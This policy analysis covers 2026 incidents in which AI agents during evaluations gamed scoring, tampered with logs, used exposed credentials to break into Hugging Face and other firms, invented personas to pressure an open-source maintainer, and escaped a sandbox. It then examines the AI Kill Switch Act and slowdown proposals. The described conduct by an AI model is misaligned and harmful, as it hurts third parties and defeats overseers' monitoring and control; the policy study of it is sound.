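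By July 8 the agents had found new ways to do both things. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents looked for the answers on other companies' computers. On July 10 one of them found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, agents used the credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers.

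OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently. They found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

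The agents reached five customer datasets, one database, internal credentials and some code repositories (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it released. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI said agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been far worse.

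Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems, went to the police and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's own research network. A security alert there on July 19 led staff to shut down the tests, and the next day they linked them to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI then locked away the main model involved and paused some training. It had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but hadn't been running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

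Despite the improvements made after the July failures, another OpenAI agent got from a training sandbox onto the internet in September and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI paused training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

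### Anthropic, Meta and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that after a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, the test machines had internet access that neither company knew about. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it mistook real computers for part of the exercise.

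In the most serious incident, Claude stole credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. One system belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The registry's automatic defenses removed the package. In the remaining incident, an experimental model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

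Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on July 23, the day it began the review. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything.

Meta's case seems to have had the same cause. In a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News, Meta said that Irregular had mistakenly given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Information reported that the model had altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that the case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action," as quoted in The News. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and said it was still investigating.

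AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The behavior began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and ended every run within an hour.

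### Which doubts the incidents weaken

The incidents count most against doubts about AI's capability, at least in hacking. El Louadi's description of current models as "narrow" is hard to reconcile with hundreds of agents dividing up the work of breaking into a technology company. But developers had removed safeguards that their products normally have. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore better evidence of danger inside AI companies and testing labs than of danger from the chatbots that people use at home.

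Skill at hacking also doesn't show that AI can help someone make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is more direct evidence than a written exam because the novices had to handle materials as well as know facts. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models available at the end of 2026.

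Doubts about loss of control have weakened, but people still disagree about how much. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several reasons to play down the OpenAI case: the company had turned off some guardrails, it may have built the sandbox badly, and AI models have cheated on tests for years. The post nevertheless concludes that people who deny this was a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK, thinks "AI went rogue" misdescribes the AISI case, because the agent was told to solve a hard problem and deception was a by-product.

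The developers' explanations differ too. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the breach to models resorting to misaligned strategies when their tasks were hard.

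The models' written reasoning is the best evidence on this question. In all six Anthropic runs, Claude began attacking a real company because it mistakenly thought it was in a simulation. In four of them, it later recognized that the company was real and carried on, in two cases reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. At OpenAI, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized." Another decided against doing real harm, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part. Ahmed is right that nothing here suggests malice, but the worry about losing control doesn't depend on malice. It includes systems that pursue an ordinary task by means their operators had tried to block, without the operators noticing.

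Other skeptics suspected a publicity stunt. Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asks in the title whether the case was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt." A speaker in a Tech Policy Press discussion replied that no lab would want such an incident. A stunt seems unlikely because Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, outside investigators confirmed the attack, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run. A company can still use an accident to advertise how powerful its models are, so readers have reason to give more weight to the facts in these reports than to their descriptive language.

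None of this evidence makes the extinction percentages more reliable. Researchers have now observed a few small incidents, the equivalent of small impacts in Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example, but they still have no model that connects small incidents to large ones. They don't have an agreed rate even for the small ones. Anthropic found serious trouble in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found it in about one in 12. The difference comes largely from how each organization set up its tests, so neither figure is much help in predicting what will happen elsewhere.

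The July failures do little to answer doubts about whether emergency powers would work. No official could have ordered a shutdown during the attack on Hugging Face, because neither the government nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The attack came mainly from an internal research model, so switching off ChatGPT would have achieved nothing. Security staff, a cautious volunteer and automatic defenses stopped the worst of it.

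OpenAI's repairs turned out in September to be inadequate, so supporters of emergency powers could argue that a government should be able to keep training halted until someone independent has checked them. That is a reasonable use for a shutdown power, but a standing inspection rule would achieve the same thing. A duty to report early warning signs might have helped more than either, since OpenAI's staff had seen some of those signs seven weeks before the company understood them.

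### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a government has a shutdown power and a test for when to use it. Even a good test gives mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 alert periods contain a real emergency, and the test catches 90 percent of those emergencies but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other periods.

- Real emergencies: 100, of which the test catches 90.
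- Periods without an emergency: 99,900, of which 5 percent, or 4,995, set off a false alarm.
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ (90 + 4,995), or about 1.8 percent.

An official who acts on every alarm would be wrong about 98 times in 100, but a shutdown could still be worthwhile if the potential loss is large enough. Suppose a shutdown costs $500 million and, in a real emergency, has a 50 percent chance of preventing a $100 billion loss. The expected benefit of acting on an alarm is 0.0177 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or about $885 million, which exceeds the cost of the shutdown. If the potential loss is $50 billion, the expected benefit falls to about $442 million, and the shutdown costs more than it saves.

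The break-even loss is about $56.5 billion, but it changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Real emergencies | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Loss at which a shutdown breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15.4% | $6.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.8% | $56.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.3% | $12.1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.18% | $556.5 billion |

Engineers can lower the false-alarm rate with better tests, and legislators can lower it by wording a trigger narrowly, which is a large part of the dispute over the AI Kill Switch Act. Nobody knows the figure in the first column, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection again. Here it affects a practical decision, because two officials with the same test and the same alarm could reach opposite conclusions if one thinks emergencies are ten times rarer than the other does.

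The calculation also treats each shutdown as separate, which makes the power look better than it is. If an alert period lasted a week, the test in the main example would produce two or three alarms a year, nearly all of them false. Companies and the public would probably stop taking the alarms seriously, and hospitals or software firms that had lost access to their tools a few times would look for foreign models that Washington couldn't switch off.

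### The precautionary reply

Supporters of emergency powers answer that a government shouldn't wait for good statistics when the harm might be irreversible. If the first clear proof that an AI has escaped control is a disaster, it comes too late to prevent that disaster. The OpenAI case gives this argument some support. One team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders who dealt with the server crash in July didn't know how significant those signs were. By the time the company understood them, the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

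But this reasoning can justify almost anything once the imagined loss is large enough. If human extinction is counted as a $1 quadrillion loss, which is a modest figure, the $500 million shutdown is worth its cost even if only one alarm in a million is real. The same arithmetic would support reading every AI researcher's email. No evidence could count against such a measure, because a tiny probability always remains.

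Precaution can also justify the opposite policy. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack, so a government that had banned or disabled those models as a precaution would have taken away one of the company's defenses. If both acting and not acting might lead to catastrophe, a rule to avoid any chance of catastrophe gives no guidance.

A more modest version of the reply survives these objections. On this version, weak evidence can justify cheap steps that officials or companies can easily reverse, but more drastic steps need better evidence. OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind. When its monitoring system raises a very serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such a pause cost $1 million instead of $500 million, and the other invented figures stayed the same, it would be worth the cost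 whenever the possible loss exceeded about $113 million.

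## The AI Kill Switch Act and the problem of defining an emergency

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models, and it would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. Critics object to both parts, but the power to order a shutdown raises the harder question of what should count as an emergency.

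### Which companies and models the bill covers

Press accounts disagree about this. An article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), refers to AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) specifies that the money must come from the AI itself, and the text from the U.S. House of Representatives bears this out. A company counts if it meets three conditions:

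- It runs a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, at American cloud prices. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

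The bill's revenue condition refers to revenue "from such technology", which could mean revenue from one model or from all of a company's large models together. On the narrow reading, the law would not cover a model released in 2026 until 2027, because the model had no revenue in 2025. A court would probably prefer the broad reading, since the narrow one would defeat the law's purpose, but Congress could clarify the wording by adding a few words.

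The compute condition is also odd because it depends on a price. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the compute for a model that took 60 million chip-hours costs $120 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. If the price falls to $1, the same compute costs $60 million, which is below it. The bill doesn't specify which date's prices apply, so a dangerous model might fall out of coverage just because cloud computing got cheaper.

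Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, thinks very few companies would reach the revenue threshold. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Bhargava reads the bill as aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build products on their models, and expects it not to affect ordinary business users. Supporters also describe the bill as limited to the biggest firms.

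That limit could change quickly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. It would consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, how developers release the weights, and anything else the secretary thinks relevant. Nothing in the bill would stop CISA from lowering the revenue threshold to $50 million.

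### What sets off an order

The secretary could act after any of four events, provided it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
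4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the last of these as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The Act's definition is broader because it doesn't mention risk. Its open-ended list of examples includes a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Only the second trigger requires that someone has been harmed.

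Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would determine which companies and incidents count. But CISA's power to update definitions covers only companies and systems, so the agency has no express power to refine the triggers, which are the vaguest part of the bill.

After determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company might have to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut the system down completely. It would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users, and confirm that it had complied, which Homeland Security would verify. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations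 up to $2 million a day.

### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the OpenAI breach and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. The bill's text gives little support to either claim.

The main obstacle for the OpenAI case is the exclusion for testing. OpenAI wrote that the breach happened "during an internal evaluation", and its technical report calls the work "routine testing". If the exclusion covers everything an agent does during a test, the breach doesn't count, and neither do the Anthropic and Meta cases or the one at Britain's AI Security Institute. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* complains that the bill leaves out exactly the scenarios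 that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points to the mismatch.

"Outside" could also refer to a place. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers. A government lawyer could argue that the agents' activity no longer counted as testing once they left the sandbox. This argument is reasonable, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and officials would be relying on a disputed reading during an emergency.

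The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which helps explain the problem. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the sponsors later added the breach to their announcement as an example. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose. Testers provoke models into lying or resisting shutdown so that developers can fix these behaviors. If every such result could lead to a government order, companies would have a reason to test less.

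The definition of loss of control causes more trouble because it depends on the system's goal. OpenAI's agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to solve the test, but they went wrong in how they pursued it. OpenAI's description of the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" would help the government's case, as would the agents' attempts to tamper with logs, which look like concealment. Still, adding the words "or by means" to the definition would avoid the argument.

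It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the main model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes this model as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Offering systems to others is part of the bill's definition of a covered company, but a system qualifies on its compute alone. If OpenAI is a covered company because of ChatGPT, its unreleased models may be covered too, although Broadband Breakfast treats the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others.

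Even without these problems, an order would have come too late, because the secretary can't send one until someone knows which company to send it to. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to July 11 and reports that Hugging Face shut the agents out two days later, a week before OpenAI's staff connected their tests with the attack.

The bill's reporting duty might have been more useful. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, and the bill doesn't exclude incidents during training. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of what the agents were doing during training. If that was a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to Homeland Security by about mid-June, several weeks before the attack. OpenAI could have replied that nobody yet understood what the team had seen, but the bill might at least have given someone a reason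 to find out.

Fifteen days is slow for an emergency. California's deadline for the most urgent incidents is 24 hours. A separate bill from Moran would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### The June shutdown under the bill

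Lieu's office wrote that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The description is fair, but the bill would probably not have given officials a better tool.

The June order followed a jailbreak, so Fable was doing what a person had asked. As far as the public record shows, the model did not hide anything or resist instructions, and nobody was hurt. An official could try to call it a loss of control by arguing that Fable had gone against Anthropic's instructions in a "high-stakes context". But Amazon researchers reportedly found the bypass, and if they were red-teaming the model, the exclusion for testing would apply here too.

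A more basic difficulty is that the secretary can act only when an incident "has occurred". Commerce was worried about attacks that might follow if criminals learned the technique, but under the bill the secretary would have to wait for one to happen. If criminals used a jailbroken model to kill ten people, the second trigger would apply, because the developer hadn't intended it.

Some supporters seem to think the power is wider than it is. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI wrote that the government must be able to shut down AIs "when they threaten national security". Neither condition triggers the power under the bill. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in a passage on what CISA should consider when it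 writes rules about companies' shutdown capabilities.

| Event in 2026 | Closest trigger | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Loss of control | A person chose the goal, and no known harm had occurred |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Loss of control or concealment | The agents were taking a test |
| OpenAI agent that got online, September | Loss of control | The model may not count while it is in training |

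The September case fits the bill better than either of the events the sponsors cited.

This weakens one of the best arguments for the bill, that a defined process is better than improvised export controls. Under the bill, a company could look up who decides, on what grounds, and which court would hear its challenge. Anthropic couldn't look up any of these in June. But the bill has no clause displacing export law. If another jailbreak alarmed officials, they could send another letter like the June one, and they might have to, because the new law wouldn't cover the case.

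### Ordinary misbehavior as an emergency

The triggers also cover many events that nobody would call emergencies. If an AI agent tidying a company's files deletes a log that recorded one of its own mistakes, it has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. An agent that edits its own settings to finish a job faster has altered "operational rules" without authorization. Incidents like these could happen every day if the developer has hundreds of millions of users.

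A rule that requires proportionate action should prevent the secretary from shutting down a model over a deleted log. But the secretary could nearly always find some incident that met the trigger. An official who disliked a company could wait for a minor incident, find that it met the trigger, and argue later about whether the response was proportionate. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry plausible.

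Broad triggers also make the false-alarm problem worse. Companies would have to report every covered incident, so CISA could receive thousands of trivial reports and struggle to spot the one that mattered. Or companies would report only the incidents they judged serious enough, and the requirement would have little effect.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws finer distinctions. It separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. It divides the first group into accidents, which call for automatic circuit breakers, and adversarial cases, which call for responses that escalate in stages. It also defines three classes of severity. Congress wouldn't need to copy this scheme, but the bill could reserve its strongest orders for actual or imminent serious harm and require only a report for incidents like the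 deleted log.

### The secretary as judge

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches without having made clear who would use them, what they would turn off or what would justify using them. The article is about kill-switch proposals in general. The Lieu bill does settle the first question, since it gives the power to the homeland security secretary.

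The secretary and the CISA director, through whom the secretary would act, are both political appointees. Between them, they would find that an incident had occurred, issue the order, rule on the company's request to reconsider it, and set the fine. The other two officials must be consulted but don't have to agree. In the Pentagon dispute, the under secretary who was negotiating Anthropic's contract also wrote the memo calling the company a risk, and the bill would not rule out a similar overlap.

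Supporters can reply that somebody has to decide, and that companies are poorly placed to do it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies would have little incentive to use a kill switch even if they had one, because shutting down a product costs money and helps competitors. This seems right, and it is a good reason to give the decision to someone outside the company, but it doesn't show that a cabinet secretary should decide alone. In the same article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that people would have to decide when to use the switch, possibly before they had all the information.

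A company's chance to object would come after the shutdown had begun. Suppose the secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday:

- By noon on Wednesday, the company can ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
- By the following Monday, the secretary must answer. If no answer comes, the request has failed.
- Within 60 days of the order, the company can ask the D.C. Circuit appeals court to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

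The text doesn't appear to make the company wait for the secretary before going to court, and courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they review it. But the outcome can depend on which court hears the case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, while a trial judge in San Francisco had blocked the wider measures within 17 days.

Few companies would risk defying an order while they waited. A company that held out for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, could face a fine of $360 million. One that barely met the revenue threshold could owe the whole $500 million after 25 days. The secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for the maximum.

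Acting first and hearing objections later is normal where delay could kill people. Aviation regulators, for example, can ground an aircraft before hearing from the airline. The Kill Switch Act is weaker on what happens after the first week, because its orders have no expiry date. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, whose emergency powers one critic called "dictatorial", would have ended the administrator's orders after two months unless the president approved them. The Kill Switch Act also does not require the secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed, although doing so is one of Rita Floyd's conditions for a justified emergency measure.

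The public might also learn little about why a model became unavailable. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but with no deadline, and nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Companies would also have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". An emergency order could require such suspensions. Read literally, the clause would let the secretary, after one incident, direct a company to cut off people who seemed likely to break its terms of service. The proportionality requirement should rule out most abuses, but a department that also enforces immigration law has many reasons to be interested in particular people. The clause adds little to safety, and Congress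 could limit it to users connected with the incident.

### Losing services that people depend on

When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, security teams and allied governments lost tools they were using. One of CyberScoop's main objections is that a shutdown would do more damage as companies build AI into banking, power and water systems.

The sponsors advertise a graduated response, in which the government would start by slowing a system down. The idea is sound, but the bill only partly delivers it. CISA must "consider" requiring companies to be able to slow a model, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. It could still leave these requirements out of the rules. The bill also lists the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure as something to weigh when writing the rules, but doesn't tell the secretary to weigh it before issuing an order. The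 order must be proportionate to the incident, and that requirement doesn't mention the harm done by the shutdown itself.

Suppose a model used by 2,000 hospitals starts altering its safety settings, and nobody knows why. Stopping the model within the hour might be a proportionate response to the incident. A secretary who also considered the effect on the hospitals might move them to last year's version first and accept a few more hours of risk. The bill should require the secretary to consider both options.

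Bhargava reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for similar powers in their contracts, because the vendors run the systems and customers can't turn them off on their own. A hospital gains control over the risk if it can stop a vendor's system from acting in its own wards, but loses control if the vendor may have to shut the system down for everyone.

Foreign customers have the same worry, and they can't vote in American elections. According to Politico, Reuters reported the day before Lieu introduced the bill that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology. CyberScoop asks which foreign government would want to run American agents on these terms. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues the opposite, that companies able to stop their agents will win customers that competitors can't. Both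 could be true, because a customer may like a supplier that can stop its product but dislike a government that can force it to.

### Is a shutdown mechanism a backdoor?

CyberScoop's main objection is that a required kill switch is a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and attackers then look for. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that Nvidia also cited in arguing against remote controls on hardware. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch would put a service's availability at risk.

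The comparison is weaker than that concession suggests. The Clipper Chip gave the government a way to decrypt communications itself, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the company would keep control of the mechanism and the government would order the company to use it. Companies that run models on their own servers can already switch those models off. Anthropic did so within hours in June, and Vermeer calls a local cutoff "technically trivial." For these models, the bill would mostly require companies to do something they can already do.

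A hacker or disgruntled employee who got hold of the shutdown controls could still take a service offline at the worst moment, and a forged order might do the same. CISA could reduce these dangers by requiring two-person approval for any shutdown and a secure way to confirm that an order is real.

The backdoor argument is much stronger where a model runs on the customer's machines. A power company might keep its own copy on a closed network to prevent outsiders from interfering with it. If the developer had to be able to shut down that copy, the network would need an outside connection, which attackers could look for.

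The military is the clearest case. Anthropic can't shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 opposes giving any company that ability. The Kill Switch Act has no exemption for military systems, so taken literally, it could require companies to have the ability the memorandum opposes. CISA could probably avoid the conflict by leaving these copies out of its definition of covered systems, but Congress would do better to write the exemption itself.

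In the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a University of Florida group who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists doubt that the switch would work. They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. They argue that the bill wouldn't fix the problem its supporters worry about and "will invite new risks and dangers" for infrastructure. They would prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

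Their scenario shows why a switch can't be just another program on the same servers, because an AI that controls the servers would also control the switch. Cutting the power or the network connection would still work, provided the people responsible knew where the model was running. This is a reason to require a physical cutoff and to test it regularly. The bill makes companies "maintain" the ability to shut down but doesn't expressly require them to practice. The scenario also suggests that an order would add little, since the operators are already trying to stop the machine.

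Some writers object to the "kill switch" metaphor. Wintermeier argues in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* that it hides how models work and how they get out of control. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, also quoted by Hall, prefers to describe a set of actions that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks these will fail if companies haven't decided in advance how to use them. The bill's text is closer to Kahana's idea than its title is, but the title describes accurately enough the power to issue orders, which is the part people fear.

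### What redrafting could fix

Much of the criticism is about wording, and Congress could answer it without giving up the bill's purpose. The most useful changes would be to:

- limit the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the test and affect only people who agreed to take part;
- require serious harm, or an imminent risk of it, before the secretary can order a full shutdown;
- make every order expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge has seen the evidence and agreed to extend it;
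- make the secretary weigh the harm of a shutdown, and use a backup or an earlier version where one is safe;
- stop officials from using export controls to do what this law doesn't allow.

The second change would widen the power in one respect by letting the secretary act before anyone was hurt. Critics might reasonably accept that in return for judicial oversight and an expiry date. The last change would be the hardest to pass because administrations dislike giving up powers.

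Other objections would apply however the Act was worded. Someone would have to judge an unfamiliar danger quickly, and foreign customers would know that Washington could cut off their access. The law would do nothing about copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Even a well-worded limit would work only if officials respected it or a company could afford to sue.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, after the November election and before the new Congress starts in January, and told Bloomberg Government that it was a "common sense idea". If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill dies and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be in a stronger position to do that, because on November 18 House Democrats elected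 him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

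## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the advantage to leading companies

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a government official power over AI companies. In September 2026, the heads of several of those companies asked for a different exception to normal law that would let them agree with each other to slow down. Competition officials, economists and digital rights groups suspected that the leading companies would benefit most.

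### What Amodei proposed and who backed it

Support for a slowdown had been growing all summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics immediately alleged regulatory capture and asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

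On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a detailed plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which made progress much faster, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how far a group of misaligned agents would go. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not want to halt training. He thought that an extra year or two of work on safety, before models became critically capable, could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps:

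1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

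Amodei wanted governments to make the first step compulsory for Anthropic's rivals. The second step was legally difficult because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver that would only require governments to permit the companies' talks, not join them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption". Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had also tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the defense bill.

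Other AI leaders quickly supported the call. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella was less enthusiastic. He supported independent evaluators but warned that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities."

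Amodei's move was unusual in terms of securitization theory. He named a threat and proposed an exceptional measure, but his measure would have relaxed a law for companies, while the other proposals would have given the government more power.

### Two ways a safety rule can help the companies it binds

Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave the clearest official statement of the objection. He said that companies that ask for regulation are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if they want an antitrust exemption as well. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

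Ferguson's suspicion has a long history in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A favorable rule may be worth a fortune to each of five companies while costing millions of customers a few dollars each, so the companies have a good reason to lobby that the customers lack. Economists call the result regulatory capture. Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Ferguson was accusing AI companies of wanting control over entry. An agreement to slow down also comes fairly close to price-fixing, because it limits how hard the companies have to compete.

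Steven Salop and David Scheffman described another mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can gain from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its competitors' costs more. It doesn't need to drive them out of business, because rivals with higher costs will charge more or produce less. This can happen even if nobody lobbied for the rule, so proving that a regulator acted in good faith answers Stigler's worry but not this one.

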